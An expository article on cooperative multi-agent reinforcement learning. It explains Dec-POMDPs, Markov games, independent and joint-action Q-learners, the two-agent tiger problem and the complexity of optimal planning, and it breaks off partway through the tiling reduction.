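# Cooperative multi-agent tasks as partially observable Markov games, and what the model leaves out about independent learners

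## Background: learning alone and learning in a team

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several agents can learn, by trial and error, to act together for one shared reward. An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a robot, a traffic-light controller or a player in a video game. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots pushing a box. Each robot has only its own sensors, communication takes time that the robots could spend pushing, and how the box moves depends on both robots.

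Researchers usually model a cooperative multi-agent task as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents act at once, each sees only its own observations, and all receive the same reward. The model describes the task but does not specify how the agents arrive at their behaviour. One common approach is to use independent learners, which are agents that each learn from their own experience and treat the others as part of the environment. Whether independent learners end up working well together depends on more than the task.

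### One agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) models one agent in an environment that changes partly by chance. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s, a)$ is the expected reward for that action in that state. At each step the agent sees the state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

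A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many versions of the model discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 make a return of $1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1$. A discount below 1 keeps the sum finite when the episode never ends, and $\gamma$ can be 1 when the episode has a fixed length. The value of a policy in a state is the expected return from that state onward if the agent follows the policy, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

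Often the agent cannot see the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it instead receives an observation whose probability depends on its action and the resulting state. A robot in a corridor with two identical doors may detect a door without knowing which one it is. Its earlier actions and observations can help it tell the two places apart, so a policy for a POMDP maps whole histories to actions. Amato (2026) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. Treating each history as a state turns the POMDP back into an MDP, but the number of states grows quickly. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 observation sequences of length ten.

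### Q-learning

An agent that knows the transition probabilities and the rewards can compute a good policy before it acts at all, which is planning. Reinforcement learning is for an agent that knows neither and has to find out by acting. The simplest independent learners use a single-agent method, Q-learning, without any change. The agent keeps a table of numbers $Q(s, a)$, each an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it works out a fresh estimate $y$ of that return from what has just happened:

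$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions $b$ that the agent could take there. The agent then moves the old entry part of the way towards $y$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,(y - Q(s,a))$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry in the new state is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. From this experience, the agent calculates a return of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, which is 6 more than the current estimate. It moves the estimate a tenth of the way, to 4.6. A second identical experience would move it to 5.14.

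To learn about all its actions, the agent must sometimes try ones that look inferior. In a simple scheme, it picks a random action with a small probability and the best-looking action otherwise. In another, Boltzmann exploration, it chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/T}$. The "temperature" $T$ starts high, so that the choice is nearly random, and falls over time. In an MDP, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. For a POMDP, the update is the same with histories in place of states. The convergence proof assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed while the agent learns, which is no longer true when a second agent is learning in the same environment.

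### Two agents and one reward

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called the MDP view "solipsistic" because other agents can appear in it only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In a Markov game, each agent chooses its own action. The current state and the joint action (the list of all agents' simultaneous actions) determine the probabilities of the next state and of the rewards.

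Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, start with almost the smallest case there is. The game has one state. Agent A chooses a0 or a1, agent B chooses b0 or b1 at the same moment, and they play the same round again and again. The reward may be random. Its average, which is the same for both agents, stands in the cell:

| | b0 | b1 |
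|---|---|---|
| **a0** | x | 0 |
| **a1** | 0 | y |

Let x be 10 and y be 2. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can improve on by changing only its own part. Both (a0, b0) and (a1, b1) are equilibria, because an agent that switches alone lowers the return from 10 to 0 in the first case and from 2 to 0 in the second. A team-optimal policy is a joint policy with the highest expected return, so only (a0, b0) qualifies.

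With a common reward, every team-optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could earn more by changing its part of the policy, the whole team would earn more, so the original policy would not have been optimal. The converse is false, since (a1, b1) is a Nash equilibrium but is not team-optimal. A third equilibrium, in which each agent plays its 0-action with probability $1/6$, is worse than the other two. Each agent's two actions then earn the same average reward, $10/6$ or about 1.67, so neither agent gains by changing.

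When agents have different rewards, a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where no change helps one agent without hurting another, may not be an equilibrium. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) contrasts the cooperative case with the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal but is not an equilibrium, because each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does. A common reward removes that conflict of interest, but a team can still settle on a reward of 2 when 10 was available.

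A different difficulty arises when x and y are equal, say both 10. The game then has two team-optimal joint actions, and neither agent has a reason to prefer one of its own actions over the other. If A settles on a0 and B on b1, they earn nothing, even though each action belongs to a best joint action.

### Independent learners and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier distinguish two kinds of learner by the experience each receives. After a round, an independent learner receives its own action and the reward, while a joint-action learner receives the whole joint action and the reward. Agent A therefore keeps two estimates as an independent learner, for a0 and a1, and four as a joint-action learner, one for each cell of the table. This game has no next state, so the update simplifies to $Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a))$, where $a$ is A's own action for an independent learner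 and the joint action for a joint-action learner.

An agent may learn independently because it does not know that others exist or cannot identify what they do. Claus and Boutilier add that an agent may ignore actions it could observe. Robots often learn independently because recognising another machine's action from sensor data is hard. Independent learning also needs far less memory than learning the values of joint actions. For seven agents with six actions each, Matignon and colleagues give a total of 42 values per state for independent learners and $6^7$, or 279,936, for a table of joint actions.

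The extra information helps a joint-action learner less than one might expect. It cannot choose a cell of the table, only a row, and to compare rows it needs a guess about its partner. In the scheme of Claus and Boutilier, A counts how often B has played each action and uses the frequencies as probabilities:

$$EV(a0) = \Pr(b0)\,Q(a0,b0) + \Pr(b1)\,Q(a0,b1)$$

With the earlier payoffs of 10 and 2, if B has played b0 in one round out of ten, a joint-action learner that has learned the table correctly values a0 at $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and a1 at $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so it favours a1. An independent learner does not learn the table, but its rewards against the same partner average 1 for a0 and 1.8 for a1, so it also favours a1. The joint-action learner has a record that (a0, b0) gives a reward of 10, but this way of choosing actions uses that record only to compute the average.

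Claus and Boutilier tested independent learners and joint-action learners on the game in which either match earns a reward of 10. If both agents explore uniformly at random, an independent learner values each of its actions at 5, since its partner matches it half the time. With Boltzmann exploration and a falling temperature, small accidental differences between the estimates grow until the agents settle on matching actions. Over 100 trials of 50 rounds, the independent learners coordinated quickly and reached each of the two equilibria in about half of the trials. Joint-action learners were somewhat ahead after the same number of rounds. This game is easy because the two equilibria are equally good, so Claus and Boutilier also tested the harder climbing and penalty games, in which a failed attempt at the best joint action can be heavily penalized.

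### Who computes, from what, and who sees what

The word "decentralized" causes a good deal of confusion in this field because writers use it to describe who computes the policies, what information goes into the computation, or what each agent sees when it acts. Bernstein and colleagues describe their subject as "centralized planning for distributed agents". One planner with the complete model computes a local policy for every agent in advance. A local policy specifies which action an agent takes for each local history, which is its own record of what it did and saw. The agents then act on those records alone.

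Amato sorts learning methods into three regimes, and the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, uses the same three. The table lists them alongside planning.

| Approach | Who computes the policies | What the computation can use | What each agent's action can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for a Dec-POMDP | One planner | The full model | Its own local history |
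| Centralized training and execution | One learning algorithm | All actions and observations, and the reward | All agents' histories, through a central controller |
| Centralized training for decentralized execution | Usually one learning algorithm | All actions and observations, the reward, and often the hidden state | Its own local history |
| Decentralized training and execution | A separate algorithm for each agent | That agent's actions and observations, and the shared reward | Its own local history |

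Amato's example of centralized execution is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II with one agent controlling all the units. Centralized training for decentralized execution is the most common regime in current research. It needs a separate training phase, typically in a simulator, where the algorithm can use information that the agents will not have later. Independent learners belong to the decentralized regime, which is the only option when agents must learn while doing the task, without a prior training phase. The joint-action learner of Claus and Boutilier does not fit any of these regimes well, because each agent runs its own algorithm but sees what the others did.

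Amato also distinguishes the learning algorithm from the agent, even when both run on the same machine. The algorithm needs the reward to improve the policy, but an agent with a finished policy needs only its history to act, even where there is no reward.

The "decentralized" in Dec-POMDP refers only to acting. Amato compares the Dec-POMDP with the multi-agent POMDP, in which agents pool their observations, and finds that the two definitions have the same components but permit different kinds of policy. Calling a task a Dec-POMDP therefore restricts what an agent may use when it acts, but leaves open who computes the policies and from what information. In the game where either match gives a reward of 10, for example, a planner can pick (a0, b0) and tell A and B their actions, while two independent learners facing the same payoffs have to find a match by trial and error.

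### Where the models came from

The Dec-POMDP came at the end of a line of models, most of which relaxed some restriction of an earlier one. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined what machine-learning researchers now usually call Markov games. Solan and Vieille (2015), in a retrospective also titled *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that an equilibrium exists for two players with directly opposed interests, assuming that play ends with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped that assumption. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with extending the existence result to many players with arbitrary payoffs. Littman's 1994 paper introduced the model to machine learning, again for two opponents. In 1996 Craig Boutilier introduced the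 multi-agent Markov decision process for teams, in which all agents share one reward and have the same information. Bernstein and colleagues dropped the assumption of common information in 2000 and called their model the DEC-POMDP. Peshkin and colleagues used essentially the same model that year under the name "partially observable identical payoff stochastic game", and control theorists had studied such models before. Bernstein and colleagues set out to determine how hard these models are to solve, which nobody had yet worked out.

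## The formal definition, part by part

Researchers usually write a Dec-POMDP as a tuple, which is an ordered list of parts. The version below follows Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, with the discount factor that Amato includes:

$$\langle n,\; S,\; \{A_i\},\; P,\; R,\; \{\Omega_i\},\; O,\; b_0,\; H,\; \gamma \rangle$$

The two-agent tiger problem illustrates each part of the definition. In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, Nair, Tambe and colleagues adapted it from an older single-agent problem, and researchers have often used it since to test planning methods. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure behind the other, and neither agent knows which is which. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door.

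| Part | Meaning | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Number of agents | 2 |
| $S$ | Set of states | Tiger left, tiger right |
| $A_i$ | Set of actions of agent $i$ | Listen, open left, open right |
| $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ | Probability of next state $s'$ after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ | The tiger stays put if both agents listen; otherwise it is left or right with probability 0.5 each |
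| $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ | Reward to the team | See the next table |
| $\Omega_i$ | Set of observations of agent $i$ | Hear left, hear right |
| $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ | Probability of joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ | If both agents listen, each independently hears the correct side with probability 0.85; otherwise each sound has probability 0.5 |
| $b_0$ | Probabilities of the starting states | 0.5 and 0.5 |
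| $H$ | Horizon, the number of steps | Free to choose, for example 3 |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor | 1 |

A bold letter stands for a list with one entry per agent. The set of joint actions is the product $A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$. In this example there are $3 \times 3 = 9$ joint actions and $2 \times 2 = 4$ joint observations. The functions $P$, $R$ and $O$ all take the joint action as input, so the tuple does not specify the effect of one agent's action by itself.

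The rewards come from Nair and colleagues:

| Joint action | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| One listens, one opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, one opens right | +9 | −101 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |

Each agent that listens reduces the reward by 1. The penalty for opening the tiger's door is smaller when both agents open it than when only one does. Opening different doors always reduces the reward by 100, even though one agent finds the treasure. The agents therefore have a strong reason to act alike.

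### One step in order

In the timing of Oliehoek and Amato, a step runs as follows.

1. The environment is in some state, say tiger left, which the agents cannot see.
2. Each agent chooses an action on the basis of its own local history. Suppose both listen.
3. The state and the joint action fix the reward, here −2.
4. The environment draws the next state from $P$. Since both agents listened, the tiger stays on the left.
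5. The environment draws a joint observation from $O$, and each agent receives only its own entry. Agent 1 might hear left and agent 2 right, which has probability $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$.

The agents then choose again. By default they do not observe each other's actions, but the designer of a task can include those actions in the observations. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the environment determines what an observation contains, which may include information about other agents' actions. The difference in information between an independent learner and a joint-action learner can therefore come from the observation function. The model can also represent messages as actions and observations. In an example from Oliehoek and Amato, one agent can mark a blackboard and the other can observe the mark. The model does not define what the mark means, so its meaning depends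 on the agents' policies.

Definitions differ in small ways. Bernstein and colleagues let the reward and the observations depend on the old state as well as the new one. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), the reward depends on the joint action and the new state, and each observation is a fixed function of the current state. A reward that depends on the new state is easy to convert for planning, by averaging over where the action might lead:

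$$R(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\, R(s,\mathbf{a},s')$$

Another difference is whether the agents observe anything before their first action. In the tiger problem, an initial sound would give them a clue one step earlier, which could change the best policy if the horizon is short.

### Histories, policies and expected return

After $t$ steps, the local history of agent $i$ is

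$$h_i = (a_{i,0},\, o_{i,1},\, a_{i,1},\, o_{i,2},\, \dots,\, a_{i,t-1},\, o_{i,t})$$

There are $(|A_i| \cdot |\Omega_i|)^t$ such histories, where the bars denote the size of a set. In the tiger problem this is $6^t$, or 216 after three steps. A local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action for each local history. A joint policy is a collection of local policies, and the probability of a joint action is their product:

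$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The product form means that, once the local histories are fixed, each agent makes its random choices independently of the others. In the earlier game in which either match earns 10, no product of local policies can play (a0, b0) half the time and (a1, b1) the other half in a single round, because that would require a shared source of randomness. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) distinguishes "product" policies from correlated ones, in which the agents share a random seed.

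With a common reward, a shared seed cannot raise the best expected return. The expected return with a seed is an average over deterministic joint policies, and an average cannot exceed the best of them. Private randomness does not help either. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008) proves that every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic. This holds because, when all but one agent's part of an optimal joint policy is fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem and has a deterministic policy that does at least as well as its current one. Replacing each agent's policy in turn never lowers the return, so the resulting deterministic joint policy is also optimal.

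Deterministic policies also need less input, because an agent that follows one can work out its past actions from its observations. The policy only has to map observation histories to actions. For two steps of the tiger problem, it specifies one action for the start, one for after the agent hears left and one for after it hears right. With three possible actions in each case, there are $3^3 = 27$ local policies, and two agents have $27^2 = 729$ joint policies.

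The expected return of a joint policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; b_0, \pi\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. For a deterministic joint policy, a planner can compute it backwards from the last step. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the joint action that the policy selects for the joint history $\mathbf{h}$. Then

$$V(s,\mathbf{h}) = R(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}) \sum_{\mathbf{o}} O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a},s')\, V(s',\mathbf{h}\mathbf{a}\mathbf{o})$$

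Here $\mathbf{h}\mathbf{a}\mathbf{o}$ is the joint history with the new actions and observations added, and $V$ is zero once no steps remain. Averaging the starting value over $b_0$ gives $J(\pi)$. The calculation requires the hidden state and every agent's history, so no agent can do it from its own history alone while acting.

### One decision in the tiger problem

Suppose both agents listened at the first step and agent 1 heard the tiger on the left. The two states were equally likely beforehand, so agent 1 assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being there. Agent 2 heard the same side if both agents heard correctly or both heard wrongly, which has probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. Agent 1 is therefore more certain of where the tiger is than of what agent 2 heard.

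A natural rule is for each agent to open the door away from the sound it heard. If both follow it, agent 1 opens the right door, and there are four possible cases:

| Tiger | Agent 2 heard | Probability | What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7225 | Both open right | +20 |
| Left | Right | 0.1275 | They open different doors | −100 |
| Right | Left | 0.0225 | Both open right | −50 |
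| Right | Right | 0.1275 | They open different doors | −100 |

The expected reward is $14.45 - 12.75 - 1.125 - 12.75 = -12.175$. By symmetry, it is the same if agent 1 heard the sound from the right. If both agents listen again, the reward is −2. This is the best they can do if this is the last step. Each agent has nine deterministic rules for turning its one sound into an action, and none of the 81 pairs of rules has an expected reward above −2.

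If agent 2 knew what agent 1 had heard and both acted on that sound alone, they would open the right door together, and their expected reward would be $0.85 \times 20 - 0.15 \times 50 = 9.5$. Agent 1 has the same evidence about the tiger in both calculations, so the loss of almost 22 comes from the agents acting on separate sounds.

A second round of listening makes opening a door worthwhile. Oliehoek and Amato draw an optimal joint policy for three steps in which each agent listens twice and then opens a door only if both sounds came from the same side. With the tiger on the left, an agent hears left twice with probability 0.7225, right twice with probability 0.0225, and one of each with probability 0.255. The third step then has six possible outcomes:

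| What the agents do | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both open right | 0.5220 | +20 |
| One opens right, one listens | 0.3685 | +9 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 |
| One opens left, one listens | 0.0115 | −101 |
| Both open left | 0.0005 | −50 |

These average about 9.19. Subtracting 4 for the two rounds of listening leaves an expected return of about 5.19.

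The figure of 0.85 rests on an assumption about the partner. A sound carries information only if both agents listened. If agent 2 opens a door at the first step with probability $q$, then agent 1, having listened and heard left, should give the tiger being left a probability of

$$(1-q) \times 0.85 + q \times 0.5$$

For $q = 0.2$, this is 0.78. A planner knows $q$ because it chose agent 2's policy, but an independent learner does not, and $q$ may also change as agent 2 learns.

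### Special cases

Setting $n = 1$ turns a Dec-POMDP into a POMDP, and if the single agent also sees the state, into an MDP. An agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief, which is a probability for each state, updated after every action and observation. An agent in a Dec-POMDP cannot do this from the tuple alone, because the update needs the joint action and the agent knows only its own part of it. Even if the agent knows its partners' policies, a belief over states is not enough, since it must also predict what they will do. In the tiger problem, agent 1 needed both the 0.85 and the 0.745.

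A model with one state and one step is a matrix game, like the payoff tables in the previous section. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) derives matrix games from Markov games in this way, for two players who each choose to cooperate or defect. With one state and many steps, the agents play the same game repeatedly. The repetition doesn't help agents whose joint policy is fixed in advance, since they can play the best joint action every time, but learners need it to find out which joint action is best.

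If each agent's own observation always identifies the state, the model reduces to Boutilier's multi-agent MDP. A local policy can then map states to actions without history. A planner can treat the team as one agent that chooses joint actions, solve the resulting MDP and give each agent its part of the solution. Oliehoek and colleagues caution that searching for the local policies separately can cause coordination errors. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, goes further, arguing that treating a common-reward game as an MDP over joint actions is correct for a central planner but "silently false for independent learners". The MDP has the right optimal value, but where several joint actions are optimal, it does not show which one each agent will aim for.

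In other tasks, no agent can identify the state alone, but the agents' combined observations always determine it. Bernstein and colleagues call this property joint observability, and a Dec-POMDP that has it a decentralized MDP, or Dec-MDP. Formally, there must be a function $J$ such that $J(o_1, o_2) = s'$ whenever the joint observation $(o_1, o_2)$ has a positive probability in the new state $s'$. A typical case is a team of robots in which the state consists of all their positions and each robot knows only its own. The tiger problem is not a Dec-MDP, because both agents can hear the tiger on the wrong side. Joint observability does not help an agent that cannot see the others' observations, and it does not lower the worst-case complexity of finding the optimum.

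At the other extreme, the observations carry no information at all. Each agent can then only follow a sequence of actions fixed in advance.

If the agents can have different reward functions, the model becomes the more general partially observable Markov game, which many writers call a partially observable stochastic game. Garrido-Merchán treats the common-reward version and the Dec-POMDP as the same tuple under two names, so no theorem is needed to connect them. When rewards differ, there is generally no single best joint policy, because a policy that is better for one agent may be worse for another.

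As Amato's comparison with the multi-agent POMDP showed, the tuple does not specify whether agents may pool their observations. Oliehoek and Amato call the traditional definition "underspecified" for this reason and propose a longer one. It consists of the environment, an optimality criterion, and a partial description of the agents, which limits each agent's information to its own actions and observations. Whoever solves the problem still has to choose what each agent remembers, how it updates that memory and how it acts on it. The longer definition also contains no rule for how an agent changes its policy from one episode to the next.

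### Random rewards

In the tuple above, $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is a number. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues define it that way in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), which is about agents that train separately and then have to cooperate. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues study a similar problem with language models and define $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ as a probability distribution over numbers. The reward at each step is then drawn from the distribution for the current state and joint action.

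The change makes no difference to the ranking of fixed joint policies, provided that the policies do not use rewards as input. Write $\bar{R}(s,\mathbf{a})$ for the mean of the distribution. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on one another, so for a finite horizon

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \sum_{s,\mathbf{a}} \Pr(s_t = s,\, \mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{a})\, \bar{R}(s,\mathbf{a})$$

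The probabilities on the right depend on the starting distribution, the transitions, the observations and the joint policy, but not on the rewards, because no agent reacts to a reward. Every such joint policy therefore has the same expected return in two tasks that differ only in the spread of their rewards. If joint listening in the tiger problem earned +8 or −12 with equal chance instead of a certain −2, the three-step policy above would still have an expected return of 5.19, although individual episodes would vary much more.

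A planner that knows the means can ignore the rest of the distribution, but a learner sees only individual draws, which can mislead it about which action is better.

### One draw or several

"The same reward" can mean that all agents receive the same number or that their numbers come from the same distribution. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) uses the first meaning. At each step the environment samples one reward, which all agents share. If each agent's reward were drawn separately, agent 1 might receive 20 and agent 2 nothing after the same joint action. Oliehoek and Amato formally define cooperation by the condition $R_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = R_j(s,\mathbf{a})$ for every pair of agents. This is unambiguous when the rewards are numbers, but when they are distributions, separate draws also satisfy it, so the definition has to state which is meant. Under the definition used here,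 a Dec-POMDP has a single reward draw per step, shared by all agents. Separate draws make the task a partially observable Markov game in which the agents' rewards are equal on average.

Separate draws leave the ranking of fixed joint policies unchanged, because every agent's expected return uses the same means, but they change what learners experience. Suppose two independent Q-learners each value their current action at 5, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no next state. A shared reward of 20 raises both estimates to 6.5. With separate draws of 20 and 0, one estimate rises to 6.5 and the other falls to 4.5, so one agent becomes more inclined to repeat its half of the joint action and the other less.

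Sharing a reward also differs from dividing it. Nair and colleagues describe the team's reward as "shared equally". If this means that each of two agents receives half, all expected returns halve but their ranking stays the same.

### Rewards that the agents can see

Treutlein et al. and Hayler et al. both follow the planning tradition by including actions and observations in local histories but not rewards. Oliehoek and Amato assume that agents do not observe their rewards, since a reward could reveal something about the state that the observations do not. They advise including the reward in the observation if agents are meant to see it. Liu et al. build this into their model by making each player's reward a function of that player's own observation. In the tuple above, observations depend only on the joint action and the new state, so agents can observe a random reward only if the new state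 records it.

Including rewards in the observations can change a task considerably. In the tiger problem, an agent that listens while its partner opens a door hears a meaningless sound and cannot tell that the tiger may have moved. If it saw the reward, it would know, because −2 means that the partner listened too, while +9 or −101 means that the partner opened a door. Oliehoek and colleagues remark that letting the agents notice whether they had met the tiger or the treasure would arguably be more natural, but the standard problem does not allow this.

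If agents can see rewards, the mean reward is no longer enough to rank policies. Suppose joint listening earns −2 when the tiger is on the left, and −1 or −3 with equal probability when it is on the right. The mean is −2 in both states, so every joint policy that ignores rewards keeps its old value. For a horizon of two steps, the best of these is to listen twice, for an expected return of −4. Agents that see the reward know where the tiger is after listening once, and can then open the treasure's door together for an expected return of $-2 + 20 = 18$.

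Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, include rewards in the histories for a different purpose. Their agents are self-interested, so each receives its own reward. Each agent's policy takes in all its past observations, actions and rewards. The agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode. During training they meet many different partners without being told which one they are facing, and learn to infer the partner's strategy from the history and adapt to it within the episode. The policy's behaviour therefore changes during the episode, much as a learner's would, although its parameters stay fixed.

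The same reasoning applies to the simple learners of the previous section. An independent Q-learner chooses its actions based on its own past actions and rewards. If all 50 rounds of a trial in Claus and Boutilier's experiment count as one episode and the observations include the reward, the whole learning procedure is a local policy in the sense defined above. Its expected return over the 50 rounds can depend on the full distribution of the rewards, because each reward drawn influences what the agent does next.

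## Theorems about finding the best joint policy

A Dec-POMDP planner takes the whole tuple as input and computes every agent's local policy before any agent acts. When the horizon is finite, it can search only deterministic policies, because at least one deterministic joint policy is always optimal. The proof by Oliehoek and colleagues replaces an agent's random choices at each step with one random draw of a complete deterministic policy at the start. If the agent remembers its own history, this leaves the probabilities of its behaviour unchanged. The expected return of a randomized joint policy is therefore an average over the returns of finitely many deterministic ones, so it cannot exceed the best of them.

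### Counting the candidates

In the tiger problem, an agent has one possible observation history before its first action, two before its second and four before its third. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, there are $2^H - 1$ histories, with three possible actions for each, so an agent has $3^{2^H-1}$ deterministic policies.

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
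| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 5 | 31 | about $6 \times 10^{14}$ | about $4 \times 10^{29}$ |

A computer that evaluated a million joint policies per second would finish horizon 3 in five seconds and horizon 4 in about six and a half years. For $n$ agents with $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ observations each, the number of joint policies is

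$$|A|^{\,n(|\Omega|^H-1)/(|\Omega|-1)}$$

This growth is doubly exponential, since the horizon is in the exponent of an exponent.

Multi-agent A*, which Oliehoek and colleagues generalize, can find the best joint policy without trying every candidate. It builds joint policies from the first step onwards. For each partial policy, it adds the expected return so far to an optimistic estimate of the return from the remaining steps, and discards the policy if the total is below the return of the best complete policy found so far. The estimates come from easier versions of the task in which the agents share their observations. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a shorter delay in sharing never lowers the best expected return, so each of these versions gives an upper bound on the return in the original task.

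The bounds can be far from the true value. With two steps of the tiger problem, the best return is −4. If the agents could immediately share what they heard, they could listen once and then open a door together whenever the sounds matched, for an expected return of about 10.8. If they could see after the first step where the tiger was, the expected return would be 18. Tighter bounds take longer to compute but let the search discard more candidates. Oliehoek and colleagues found the optimum for four steps, an expected return of 4.80. This is below the 5.19 for three steps because the agents cannot stop early. On a firefighting problem with four houses and four steps, some of their searches with the loosest bound did not finish within five days.

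A method that takes less computation is to fix all policies but one, compute the best reply to them, and repeat with the next agent until no agent can improve. At horizon 3 of the tiger problem, each round compares at most 2,187 policies instead of 4.8 million pairs. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) calls the resulting joint policy "person-by-person optimal". It is a Nash equilibrium but need not be team-optimal. In the earlier game with payoffs of 10 and 2, a planner that starts from (a1, b1) stops there immediately.

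### Why a second agent makes planning harder

Better search methods can't remove the difficulty in general. Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so Bernstein and colleagues set a threshold $K$ and ask whether some joint policy has an expected return of at least $K$. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard as answering this question. The answer's worst-case cost depends on the model:

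| Model, finite horizon | Complexity | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | Problems that need only polynomial memory, though possibly exponential time |
| Dec-POMDP or Dec-MDP with at least two agents | NEXP-complete | Problems that a machine able to guess a solution could solve in exponential time |

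"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe growth relative to the length of the problem's description. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. P and NEXP provably differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP. If EXP (the problems solvable in exponential time without guessing) also differs from NEXP, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

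Bernstein and colleagues assume a horizon shorter than the number of states. The problem is at least as hard for longer finite horizons. With an infinite horizon it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance.

For one half of the proof, a nondeterministic machine can guess a joint policy in exponential time, because the number of histories is at most exponential. It can then compute the policy's expected return, also in exponential time, and compare it with $K$.

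The other half translates a known NEXP-complete problem, tiling, into a Dec-MDP with two agents. A tiling problem specifies the side length of a square board, some types of tile, and rules about which types may be neighbours. The question is whether tiles can fill the board without breaking a rule, with a particular type in the corner. The description gives the side length in binary, so it can be tiny compared with the board. Ten bits are enough to describe a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, which has over a million squares. The corresponding Dec-MDP runs for 44 steps in five phases:

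1. Select: the environment randomly picks one bit position in each agent's future address, and the value of that bit. It stores only these. Each agent sees the stored bit of the other's address but not which of its own bits is stored.
2. Generate: each agent receives the address of a random square, bit by bit. The environment forgets all but the stored bits.
3. Query: each agent names a tile for its square.
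4. Echo: each agent repeats its address. An error in the stored bit costs 1. Meanwhile the environment works out whether the two squares are identical or adjacent.
5. Test: the agents lose 1 if their tiles break a rule that applies to the two squares.

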